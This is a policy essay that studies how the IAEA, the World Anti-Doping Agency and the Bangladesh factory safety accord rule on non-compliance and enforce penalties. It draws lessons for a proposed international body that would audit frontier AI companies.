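These penalties made more sense in 1956. The Statute's drafters imagined an agency that would store nuclear material and supply it to its members, so losing its help could have stopped a country's nuclear programme. In practice, states mostly bought their reactors and fuel from one another. A country that can enrich its own uranium has little to lose from these penalties.

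In April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, and reported the country to the UN Security Council. In June 1994 the Board suspended the agency's non-medical assistance to North Korea, which quit the agency three days later.

North Korea stayed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged it to accept inspections, until it announced its withdrawal in January 2003. It had first given notice in March 1993 but suspended that notice a day before it took effect, so in 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. North Korea had expelled the inspectors a few weeks before announcing its withdrawal, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

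### Iran's first case

The Board has ruled against Iran twice, 20 years apart. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it processed and stored it. The Board did not rule on those failures until 24 September 2005, when it found non-compliance in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005).

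The resolution postponed the decision on the "timing and content" of the report to the UN. The Board deferred the report again that November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006).

On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006) lists Russia and China among those in favour. The resolution (IAEA, 2006) asked the Director General to tell the Security Council which steps the Board required of Iran.

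Iran replied that it would end UN inspections and pursue full-scale enrichment, according to Dawn's *IAEA votes for taking Iran issue to UNSC* (2006). Basic inspections continued, but a later IAEA report (2025) confirms that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month. This optional agreement, which Iran had followed voluntarily since December 2003, gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

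The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 and added more until 2010. Most of them ended after a 2015 deal in which Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme.

### The June 2025 ruling and the fifteen-month wait

The second case began when inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The agency spent years asking Iran for an explanation. The Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, and that the agency couldn't tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or kept outside inspection.

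On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), cited both grounds, the breach itself and the agency's inability to rule out diversion. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 abstained (Murphy, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*, Reuters, 2025). Two members didn't vote, according to the German broadcaster DW.

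The Board again put off reporting to the UN, in almost the same words as in 2005. The next day Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States soon joined in. The resolution called for a diplomatic solution and did not authorise force. A ruling made only a day earlier is very unlikely to have changed Israel's plans, but it gave supporters of the strikes something to cite.

The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts that the Board then deferred the report in September 2025 and March 2026, and sent none after its resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026. In the June resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Board regretted that Iran had failed to remedy its non-compliance for a year, but did not refer the case. In September the UK, France, Germany and the US told the other members that the inspectors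 "have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same".

The Board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. One member didn't vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. The report came 454 days after the ruling, compared with 133 days in the first case.

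| Board vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Non-compliance, report deferred | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Non-compliance, report deferred | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Non-compliance not remedied, still no report | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

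Iran's foreign ministry called the 2026 decision unlawful and said the attacks had caused the supposed violations, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks could explain why inspectors can't reach the bombed plants, but not the uranium particles, which the agency had been asking about for years before the attacks. The inspectors' finding on the particles is therefore much harder to dismiss than the timing of the Board's decisions, which depended on diplomacy throughout.

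### Sanctions with nobody to enforce them

UN sanctions on Iran had already returned a year before the referral, through a mechanism known as snapback. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal, a participant could complain that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto continued relief, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions, as they normally could.

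France, Germany and the UK complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Kitsell, 2025), the British ambassador to the agency told the Board that six Security Council resolutions were back in force. The three governments didn't need the Board's ruling to restore the sanctions. In a United Nations transcript, the UK instead cites Iran's failure to keep its commitments under the deal, which it says the inspectors documented in more than 60 reports over six years.

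Snapback allowed a penalty to get past a veto, but it did not ensure that anyone would apply it. Russia and China reject the sanctions as illegitimate. By December 2025, Security Council members disagreed even about whether they could still meet on the 2015 deal, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). In September 2026, the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

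The Security Council discussed Iran in October 2026, but the threat of Russian and Chinese vetoes made the referral largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

An AI agency could copy the reversed veto. For instance, a ban on chip exports could take effect 30 days after a ruling unless member states voted to stop it. But the ban would work only if the countries that make the chips chose to apply it.

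### Inspections since February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the months before the Board's September meeting, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility. Inspectors returned on 12–15 September, but only to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

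The most important uranium is elsewhere. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes over 200 kg of this uranium remains at one site, which would be nearly five significant quantities.

Inspectors should check such material every month, but by the Board's meeting on 19 November they had not seen it for about 17 months. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit.

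The agency has also never visited the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. It has also complained about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect confidential information.

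The worry isn't absurd, though it may be a convenient excuse. An inspection report would describe what survived the bombing, and the safeguards template lets the agency give specific details to the Board, where the United States has a seat, when the agency's work requires it. The agency's November report was confidential, yet the Associated Press saw it on the day it went to member states. AI developers would have a similar but milder worry if their rivals' governments sat on the body that received the auditors' reports.

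### How a ruling can cost inspectors their access

Iran has answered several Board decisions by reducing cooperation or expanding its programme. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the 2006 referral, and announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges after the June 2025 ruling. When the Board passed another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an agreement on how to resume inspections of the bombed sites, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

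The 2006 case is the clearest evidence that a ruling can reduce access, because Iran was not under attack at the time. In 2025 the bombing probably mattered more than the resolutions. Iran also threatened to retaliate before the September 2026 vote, but inspectors got into Bushehr a few days later. By then Iran had hardly any access left to withdraw.

A state can threaten to limit inspections if the Board rules against it, because inspectors need its permission to enter. The Board has to weigh the value of a ruling against the evidence it may lose. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance each year of detecting a secret bomb project, and a ruling would cut this to 20%. Over three years, the chance of detection would fall from 94% to 49%. The ruling would have to put enough pressure on the state to make up for that loss, and the agency's own penalties are clearly too weak to do so.

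But if the Board always gave in, a state could escape any ruling by threatening to expel the inspectors. Refusing access should therefore have its own penalty, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

### The case for letting the Board wait

Critics want the IAEA to keep out of politics. An international commission argued in 2009 that a delay of nearly three years in Iran's first case had put the agency's credibility at risk, and that the agency should confine itself to technical judgments. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls for a clear definition of non-compliance and for generic resolutions that would not affect states in good standing. Settling the consequences before the next violator is known makes it harder for states to protect a friendly government.

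A reply to the commission, published by the Arms Control Association, argues that the Statute requires the Board to judge more than technical facts. This argument has some merit, because almost every country makes bookkeeping mistakes and someone has to decide which ones are serious. In 2004 the Board learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium. It expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, because the quantities were tiny and South Korea was cooperating. That was probably sensible, although Iran could reasonably ask whether an American ally would always get the benefit of the doubt.

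Delaying a referral to the Security Council can also win votes for it. Russia and China abstained on Iran's case in September 2005 but voted to refer it in February 2006. Winning them over was a major reason for the delay, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Since both countries can veto sanctions, the four-month delay may have made the sanctions of December 2006 possible.

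The second delay was much less successful. Between June 2025 and September 2026, the number of votes in favour rose from 19 to 23, but Russia and China voted against every time. Iran didn't use the extra time to cooperate either. The Board might have done better with a deadline. A requirement to report within six months of a ruling would have left plenty of time for the negotiations of 2005–06, but would have prevented the 15-month wait for Iran to change its mind.

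### What carries over to AI companies

Belfield, who proposed an AI agency on this model, thinks the comparison works because frontier training is detectable, quantifiable and concentrated. It requires huge data centres and chips that can be counted, and there are very few suppliers. The AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one, in which each controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could focus on the five to ten biggest AI companies.

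The argument depends on better models continuing to need more computing power. Belfield accepts that the argument would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training across many sites.

A limit on training computation could serve as the significant quantity for AI, and governments have already used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for extra scrutiny. But 25 kg of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1972, while a given amount of computing produces a better model every year. If developers halved the computing they needed each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it covers only a few of the largest models, but it would have to fall to keep covering all models above a fixed level of danger.

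The time limits only partly carry over to AI. The largest training runs take months, so a monthly inspection could catch one in progress. But Company A's test machine was online for three days, and an inspector who visited on one random day that month would have had about a 10% chance of finding it online. For breaches like this, auditors need tamper-proof logs, which would serve the same purpose as the IAEA's seals and cameras. Stolen model weights are even harder to handle, because a thief can copy them within hours and nobody can take an inventory of the copies.

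Access should be easier to enforce against a company than against a state. Iran can close its borders to inspectors, but a company can't stop its own country's police from entering its data centre. This advantage disappears if the government sides with the company.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, the UK and France don't have to accept them, although they have voluntarily opened some of their facilities to inspectors. An AI agency with the same exemption for leading powers would miss most of the companies it was meant to audit.

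The IAEA's Board rules on non-compliance, and each outgoing Board reserves seats on the next one for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If an AI agency reserved seats for the members most advanced in AI, the United States and China would always help judge their own companies, unless the rules made them step aside.

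## How the World Anti-Doping Agency declares organisations non-compliant

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) brings non-compliance cases much more often than the IAEA, which has ruled against only a handful of states. Most of WADA's cases are against organisations that aren't states, and no government can veto the penalty. Governments and the Olympic movement founded WADA in 1999 and share its costs. WADA can charge an organisation with non-compliance, but a court decides the case if the organisation objects.

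### The Code and its signatories

The World Anti-Doping Code defines doping and sets out how sports bodies must test athletes, hear cases and punish offenders. The 2021 version followed two years of consultation, according to WADA (2021). WADA's Foundation Board approves the Code, and its smaller Executive Committee approves the detailed standards that go with it (WADA, 2019). Both bodies have equal numbers of seats for governments and sports organisations, plus a few independent members.

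WADA separates rule-making from enforcement less than AIRA would. Its Executive Committee approves the standard for judging signatories and also decides which signatories to charge under it. A signatory's main protection is that the committee can't declare it non-compliant if it disputes the charge.

The signatories include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), international sports federations, organisers of major events, and national anti-doping organisations. Governments don't sign the Code. They have their own UNESCO convention on doping, and WADA can't penalise them for breaking it.

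Signatories do most of the athlete testing, and WADA checks whether their programmes work. An AI body that worked the same way would examine how Company A tests its models. It would look at an individual model mainly to see whether the company had tested it properly.

Signatories comply largely because they need one another. When a ruling becomes final, every other signatory has to apply it, so the IOC and the federations enforce the penalty at their own events. An AI regime could copy this by having cloud providers and large customers sign the same code as the developers. The providers and customers would then have to stop dealing with a developer if a ruling required it.

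A new Anti-Doping Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. More than 60 countries haven't finished preparing for it, according to Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026), which includes an interview with WADA's president, Witold Bańka. An AI assembly would have the same problem whenever it changed the rules. Many companies could be in breach on the first day, and the auditors would have to choose which to pursue.

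### From a questionnaire to a formal charge

WADA's compliance standard sets out the procedure for judging signatories. The current version dates from April 2024, and the *2027 International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (WADA, 2025) replaces it on 1 January 2027. WADA's marked-up comparison shows the same headings for monitoring and correction in both versions, so the basic procedure continues.

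Under the 2027 text, WADA can send each signatory a questionnaire at most once every three years. It compares the answers with other evidence, including its own database of tests. If it suspects a breach of an important rule, it can demand information at any time, and the signatory normally has 21 days to reply.

WADA can also audit a signatory in person, by video or in writing. A visit usually lasts two or three days, and the signatory gets at least a month's notice. Refusing an audit is a breach. A month's notice is reasonable for checking whether an agency has tested enough athletes over several years, but it would be far too long for Company A, which could disconnect its test machine from the internet in a minute.

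At the end of a visit, the auditors present their preliminary findings, and the signatory can object. WADA then sends a report listing what the signatory must correct and by when. The deadlines depend on how important the rule is, and a signatory that misses one gets a final extension of up to three months.

| Type of requirement | Maximum first deadline | Maximum with the final extension | Maximum first deadline for organisers of major events |
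|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| High Priority | 6 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| General | 9 months | 12 months | 6 months |

A signatory that still disputes a finding after discussing it with WADA's staff can take it to the Compliance Review Committee, and the procedure stops until there is a decision. The committee also reviews every case in which a signatory misses its final deadline. WADA describes the committee as independent and non-political. Its members must step aside if they have a conflict of interest, a rule that AIRA's constitution does not include.

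The Compliance Review Committee can recommend a charge, but the Executive Committee has to approve it. WADA then sends the signatory a formal notice of the alleged breach, the proposed penalties and the conditions for reinstatement. Urgent cases, such as deliberate breaches of Critical requirements, have a faster procedure.

A signatory that passes an audit gets written confirmation that the auditors found no breach. This helps an honest organisation more than the EU's procedure does, which never declares a company compliant. But WADA can still act on any breach the auditors missed.

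### How a charge becomes a ruling

A signatory can dispute any part of the notice. The case then goes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland, whose authority signatories accept when they sign the Code. If a signatory doesn't dispute the notice in time, it counts as having admitted the breach and accepted the penalties.

This saves WADA from proving every case in court, but it could also lead a small agency without good lawyers to accept a charge it might have beaten. An AI body could reduce this risk by paying for a start-up's defence, which would cost very little compared with the audit.

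Government delegates have less power at WADA than on the IAEA's Board. They can still protect a friendly organisation by persuading the Executive Committee not to charge it, but they can't vote down a CAS ruling. A CAS decision takes effect immediately, and the loser can challenge it only in the Swiss Supreme Court, on narrow grounds. The Executive Committee used its charging power in 2025, when it alleged that Kenya's anti-doping agency was non-compliant, according to WADA (2025).

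### Penalties and the way back

For a breach of General requirements, a signatory can lose privileges such as seats on WADA's committees, and it may have to accept outside help with its programme at its own expense. More serious breaches can bring a fine. For Critical breaches, another body can take over the signatory's testing, and its country can lose the right to host championships or fly its flag at them. The heaviest penalties, such as excluding a country's team from the Olympics, are for Critical breaches with aggravating factors (for example, a deliberate cover-up). Penalties can also increase if the signatory stays non-compliant.

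Banning a country's flag at sporting events can be an effective penalty. In October 2021 WADA declared Indonesia's anti-doping agency non-compliant because it didn't test enough. Later that month Indonesia won the Thomas Cup, the men's team championship in badminton, and its players saw their badminton association's flag raised instead of the national one. The government promised to fix the problem, and WADA lifted the ruling the following February. A symbolic penalty like this would probably have less effect on a company, because customers don't feel the loyalty to a company that citizens feel to their country.

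To return to compliance, a signatory has to correct the breach and meet any other conditions in the ruling, which can include repaying WADA's costs. The Compliance Review Committee recommends whether to reinstate the signatory, and the Executive Committee decides. If the Executive Committee refuses, the signatory can go back to CAS. AIRA's constitution doesn't describe any comparable process for reinstatement.

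WADA treats penalties as a last resort. With one listed exception, a signatory that corrects the breach before the penalties take effect avoids them, even if it missed every earlier deadline. These terms suit a poor country's agency that wants to comply but lacks staff. Offering them to a rich company that breaks rules to save money would be a mistake.

Suppose Company A saves $2 million a month by skipping a Critical safety check. Auditors discover this after a year, and the company uses the full six months it has to correct the breach. By then it has saved $36 million, and it pays no penalty. If auditors catch only half of such breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $72 million to deter the company. An AI body could still forgive honest mistakes, but it should at least take back what a company gained from the breach.

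### Russia's first ruling

WADA declared the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) non-compliant in November 2015, after an independent commission reported widespread doping in Russian athletics. At that time WADA could make the ruling but could not impose serious penalties. Before the 2016 Olympics, WADA recommended excluding the Russian team because a second investigation had found that the state was involved in the doping. The International Olympic Committee left the decision to each sport's federation, and more than 270 Russians competed.

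WADA filled this gap with its *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2018), which applied to cases that arose after 1 April of that year. The standard therefore did not cover Russia's original offence, but it did cover Russia's later conduct.

In September 2018 the Executive Committee reinstated RUSADA on the condition that WADA receive the data from Moscow's anti-doping laboratory by the end of the year. WADA had previously insisted on getting access to the laboratory first. Many athletes were furious that WADA had given up its leverage before getting the evidence.

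The Russian authorities handed over the data in January 2019, after the deadline. WADA already had an earlier copy from a whistleblower. When its investigators compared the two, they found that someone had deleted signs of positive tests. Someone had also planted messages that appeared to incriminate the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the doping scheme.

The athletes' objection was reasonable, but the early reinstatement produced evidence that WADA might otherwise never have received. That evidence is still leading to cases. On 27 November 2026, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* reported penalties for four Russian rowers that were based partly on the laboratory's data.

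The second copy exposed the tampering. Auditors of Company A would be in a similar position if its cloud provider kept separate network logs. Deleting an entry from the company's own logs would then create a mismatch, which might be easier to prove than the original breach.

### The four-year package and the court

On 9 December 2019 the Executive Committee unanimously accepted the Compliance Review Committee's recommendation of four years of penalties. Russia could not host major events or use its flag and anthem at the Olympics and world championships, and its officials could not attend. Athletes could compete as neutrals if they had no connection to the doping scheme or the cover-up. RUSADA also faced a fine of 10% of its 2019 income or $100,000, whichever was lower.

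RUSADA's supervisory board rejected the decision, according to the Russian Olympic Committee. RUSADA disputed the charge on 27 December 2019, and WADA referred the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) on 9 January 2020, according to a WADA legal note (2021).

RUSADA didn't control the laboratory, which Russian state investigators had sealed, and the people who altered the data most likely didn't work for RUSADA. But the reinstatement terms made RUSADA responsible for delivering authentic data. Since governments aren't signatories, WADA had no other Russian body it could charge over the missing data. An AI body could likewise end up charging a company whose government had ordered it to withhold evidence.

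On 17 December 2020 the court unanimously ruled that RUSADA was non-compliant, but it set the penalties at two years, according to CAS (2020). Firstpost reports that the court cited "matters of proportionality" and the need to change Russian sporting culture and encourage the next generation of athletes. The court said the lighter penalties were not "any validation of the conduct of RUSADA" or the Russian authorities, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

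The court also softened the neutrality rules. Athletes could wear the word "Russia" on their uniforms if "neutral athlete" was equally prominent. At the Tokyo Olympics the team competed in Russian colours under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee and won 71 medals.

Athletes and anti-doping campaigners condemned the ruling. Tampering with evidence in a case about state-backed doping had led to a penalty of only two years, so they could reasonably ask what would ever justify the full four. WADA (2020) was more positive and said the ruling confirmed its recommendation "in large part".

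The court was probably right to worry about young athletes, some of whom had been children when the doping took place. But that doesn't explain why it also halved the penalties for officials and the ban on hosting. It could have kept those at four years and shortened only the restrictions on athletes. An AI tribunal would face a similar choice if it wanted to punish Company A without cutting off hospitals that used its models. It could keep the full fine and delay withdrawing the models.

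The money involved was small. The court ordered RUSADA to pay WADA $1.27 million towards the cost of the investigation, more than twelve times the maximum fine of $100,000. That cap makes sense for a national agency with a small budget, but a large AI developer would hardly notice a fine of that size.

### What the year in court cost

The court ruled 374 days after the Executive Committee's decision, and the penalties didn't apply in the meantime. If the pandemic hadn't postponed the Tokyo Olympics by a year, Russia might have competed there under its own flag, unless the court had ruled sooner.

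The two-year period covered the Tokyo Games and the 2022 Winter Games in Beijing. Two more years would also have covered the 2024 Games in Paris. The effect of such a penalty depends more on which events fall within it than on its length. A six-month sales ban would hurt Company A much more if it began just before a major release than just after one.

RUSADA decided not to appeal to the Swiss Supreme Court and said it considered the matter closed, according to Interfax's *RUSADA not to challenge sanctions imposed by CAS on Russian sport* (2021). By then its director, Yuriy Ganus, who had spoken openly about Russia's doping problems, had been dismissed. His employers accused him of overspending on taxis, but Play the Game (2020), an organisation that campaigns for better governance in sport, considered it an open question whether the real reason was his outspokenness and his reluctance to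 fight WADA's penalties. An AI company's head of compliance could be just as vulnerable, so an audit body might want to require companies to explain any such dismissal.

### Non-compliant after the penalties expired

The court's penalties ended on 16 December 2022, but almost four years later RUSADA is still non-compliant. WADA confirmed this in an update on 6 November 2026, even as Russian skiers were returning to international competition, according to *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?* (Teige, 2026).

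Part of the reason is a newer dispute about Russian law, which WADA considered inconsistent with the Code. Russia amended the law in June 2026. In August its sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said that the two sides were settling their case at CAS, that an audit could follow, and that he hoped RUSADA would be reinstated in the autumn (Балакирев, 2026, *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью*).

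In September the director of RUSADA, Russia's anti-doping agency, said that WADA's experts were unwilling to visit Russia because they feared for their safety. In November WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said that WADA's trust in RUSADA remained "very low" and that the International Testing Agency, an independent body, should test Russian athletes as often as possible. Both statements appear in Lenta.ru's *Глава WADA оценил уровень доверия к российской антидопинговой системе* (2026).

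If the director's account is accurate, Russia wants an inspection and can't get one, which is roughly the reverse of the IAEA's problem in Iran. Without an inspection, RUSADA may find it hard to prove that it has changed. WADA's rules allow remote audits, but after the altered laboratory data, WADA has good reason not to rely on files that Russia sends. An inspection team from a country that both sides accept might solve the problem.

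### Twenty-three swimmers

WADA's handling of a case in China raised the question of who checks WADA itself. In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a national competition. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that they had eaten contaminated food at their hotel, and didn't suspend or name them. WADA could have appealed to CAS but chose not to, and some of the swimmers went on to win medals at the Tokyo Olympics. The public found out only in April 2024, from The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD.

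WADA says the evidence fitted contamination rather than deliberate doping, because the amounts of the drug were tiny, the swimmers had stayed at the same hotel, and some tested positive one day and negative another. WADA's scientists couldn't disprove CHINADA's explanation, and its outside lawyers advised against an appeal. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA hired to review the case, concluded in 2024 that the decision not to appeal was reasonable and that WADA had shown no favouritism towards China.

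Critics doubt that a prescription heart drug would end up in a hotel kitchen, where Chinese investigators found traces of it about two months after the competition. They also argue that even an innocent athlete who tests positive has normally committed a violation under the Code, so CHINADA should have disclosed the cases. According to the law firm Steptoe, the American Olympic swimmers Michael Phelps and Allison Schmitt criticised WADA publicly, as did Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency.

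WADA may well have been right about the contamination, but its review was a weak check because it relied largely on evidence that CHINADA and the Chinese authorities had gathered. The pandemic made visiting China very difficult, but WADA could still have published an anonymous account of the case. Scientists elsewhere could then have tested the explanation before the Tokyo Games instead of three years later.

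Cottier's review didn't fully solve the problem either, because WADA chose him and set his questions. He may have been entirely fair, but Company A's critics would be unlikely to accept a review arranged that way.

WADA's rules also make a ruling against the national agency unlikely in a case like this. Under the 2027 text, WADA reviews decisions not to pursue positive tests, but except in unusual cases it won't allege non-compliance for a single bad decision. This protects agencies from losing their status over one mistake. But one decision can cover 23 athletes, and one decision by an AI company can affect millions of users, so the size of a mistake should count as well as the number of mistakes.

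### The missing American dues

The United States was WADA's largest government funder until it withheld its $3.6 million contribution for 2024, according to Front Office Sports' *Government Didn’t Pay 2024 Dues to World Anti-Doping Agency*. It has paid nothing since. Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026) puts the debt at $11,425,221. The US objects to how WADA handled the swimmers' case and Russia's earlier doping scandal.

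The policy has continued through a change of president. Joe Biden's administration withheld the first payment, and in February 2026 Donald Trump signed a law that blocks further payments until outside anti-doping experts and independent auditors show that WADA's leadership is doing its job. Senator Marsha Blackburn called the campaign a "truly bipartisan effort", according to Steptoe. WADA rejected the audit demand that month, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*.

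An outside audit of WADA is a reasonable request, and other governments might have supported it if the US had asked for one and kept paying. Making payment depend on the result makes the audit less credible, because the auditors' findings would decide whether WADA gets its largest government contribution or the US keeps about $4 million a year. The US also has other interests, since WADA supervises the American anti-doping agency and Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics.

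Both sides have lost something in the boycott so far, and it hasn't settled the argument. Countries that don't pay lose their seats on WADA's main decision-making bodies, so the US can no longer vote there for the reforms it wants. Bańka said in February that WADA was "financially very stable" and that he hoped the US would pay and return (WTOP, 2026). *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reported that by November WADA's own risk committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk.

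The Olympic movement matches what governments contribute to WADA, so the agency could lose twice what the US withholds. The US owed $3.96 million for 2026, and losing the same amount in matching funds would bring the total to about 15% of that year's budget of roughly $51.9 million. WADA has already cut research funding and left posts vacant, according to A Mile A Minute. The boycott therefore weakens the anti-doping work that the US says it wants to strengthen.

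WADA has also considered penalties for countries that don't pay. The Associated Press reported in March 2026 that WADA's Executive Committee would discuss barring those countries' officials from major events, which could have kept Trump away from the Los Angeles Olympics. WADA strongly denied planning to discuss this and said that any decision would fall to the Foundation Board, which wasn't due to meet until November, according to GMA News' *WADA delays decision on banning national leaders from sporting events*. Fortune (2026) reported that WADA also said the rule wouldn't apply retroactively or affect the Los Angeles Games. WADA had been examining the idea since 2020, but proposing it during this dispute was unwise because it made a funding rule look like revenge on a critic.

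WADA doesn't necessarily treat a country under investigation more leniently because that country helps fund it. Russia paid WADA more than $1 million a year from 2020 to 2022, according to Athletics Illustrated, while WADA was pursuing or enforcing the case against RUSADA. Disputes over the funding formula and banking restrictions complicated later Russian payments.

An AI audit body would probably depend even more on a few funders, since most leading developers are in the United States and China. It could collect dues several years in advance, so that a government angry about a ruling couldn't immediately cut the budget. For outside reviews, it could copy the United Nations, where a board of auditors-general from three member states audits the accounts. Neither the governments with the largest AI companies nor the audit body itself should choose the reviewers.

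## Binding companies by contract in the Bangladesh factory safety accord

An international audit body with no treaty or statute behind it would have power only over companies that agreed to it. Dozens of clothing brands made a similar agreement in May 2013 when they signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with trade unions. Three weeks earlier, the Rana Plaza building outside Dhaka had collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking the contract, and in 2016 they did so with two brands.

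The WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) counts 43 companies from 13 countries, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions at the launch. By July 2015 the accord had 220 brands, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Walmart and Gap were not on the first list, as Alford (2013) noted in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, and soon started their own programme.

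The factories didn't sign the contract, but their owners had to accept inspections because the buyers, who were bound by it, insisted.

The accord was run by a steering committee on which unions and brands were equally represented, with a neutral chair supplied by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee wrote the detailed procedures, hired the chief inspector and decided disputes. AIRA would separate these powers much more. Separation probably mattered less in the accord, because unions and brands want different things and each side could watch the other.

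### Engineers' reports that anyone could read

The chief inspector had two years to get every factory inspected. Main suppliers had to accept inspections and repairs, while factories with only occasional orders got a limited check for serious risks. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) lists problems that engineers found, including overloaded columns, cracked floor supports and corrosion.

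The accord published a report on each factory, so workers could read about safety problems in their buildings, and it named factories that were slow to make repairs. It kept secret which brands bought from which factory, so shoppers couldn't find out whose clothes a factory made. A body auditing AI companies couldn't offer them this anonymity, because the makers of well-known models are public knowledge.

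*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the engineers had found 131,953 high-risk violations at the 1,621 factories then in the programme and had confirmed repairs to 97,235 of them, or 74%. In 2013, 97% of the factories had gates that could trap people in a fire, and by 2018, 96.5% of factories had fixed this. Engineers also found 50 buildings so weak that people had to leave them temporarily.

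Expensive repairs went more slowly. About 77% of the factories were behind their original deadlines, and 823 still lacked a proper fire alarm system. The accord spent about $11 million a year, or roughly $6,800 per factory, not counting the repairs.

### From a warning to the loss of every signatory buyer

The RMG Sustainability Council (2022), which now inspects the factories in Bangladesh, uses a procedure with three stages.

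1. The council sends the factory a warning letter, with copies to its customers and any union there. The factory has five days to report on the problems.
2. If the factory misses its deadlines, its managers must attend a meeting with the brands and agree to a dated repair plan. Engineers then check the work.
3. If the factory still fails, every signatory brand must stop buying from it. The council publishes the decision and hands the case to government inspectors.

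Under the original accord, 96 factories had lost their signatory customers by March 2018. Few factory owners could ignore the threat of losing these customers. Suppose a factory sells $10 million of clothes a year at a profit margin of 7.69%, the average in Anner's survey of Bangladeshi suppliers, and signatory brands buy 60% of its output. Losing those brands would cost it about $460,000 a year in profit, so $300,000 of repairs that kept them as customers would pay for themselves within a year.

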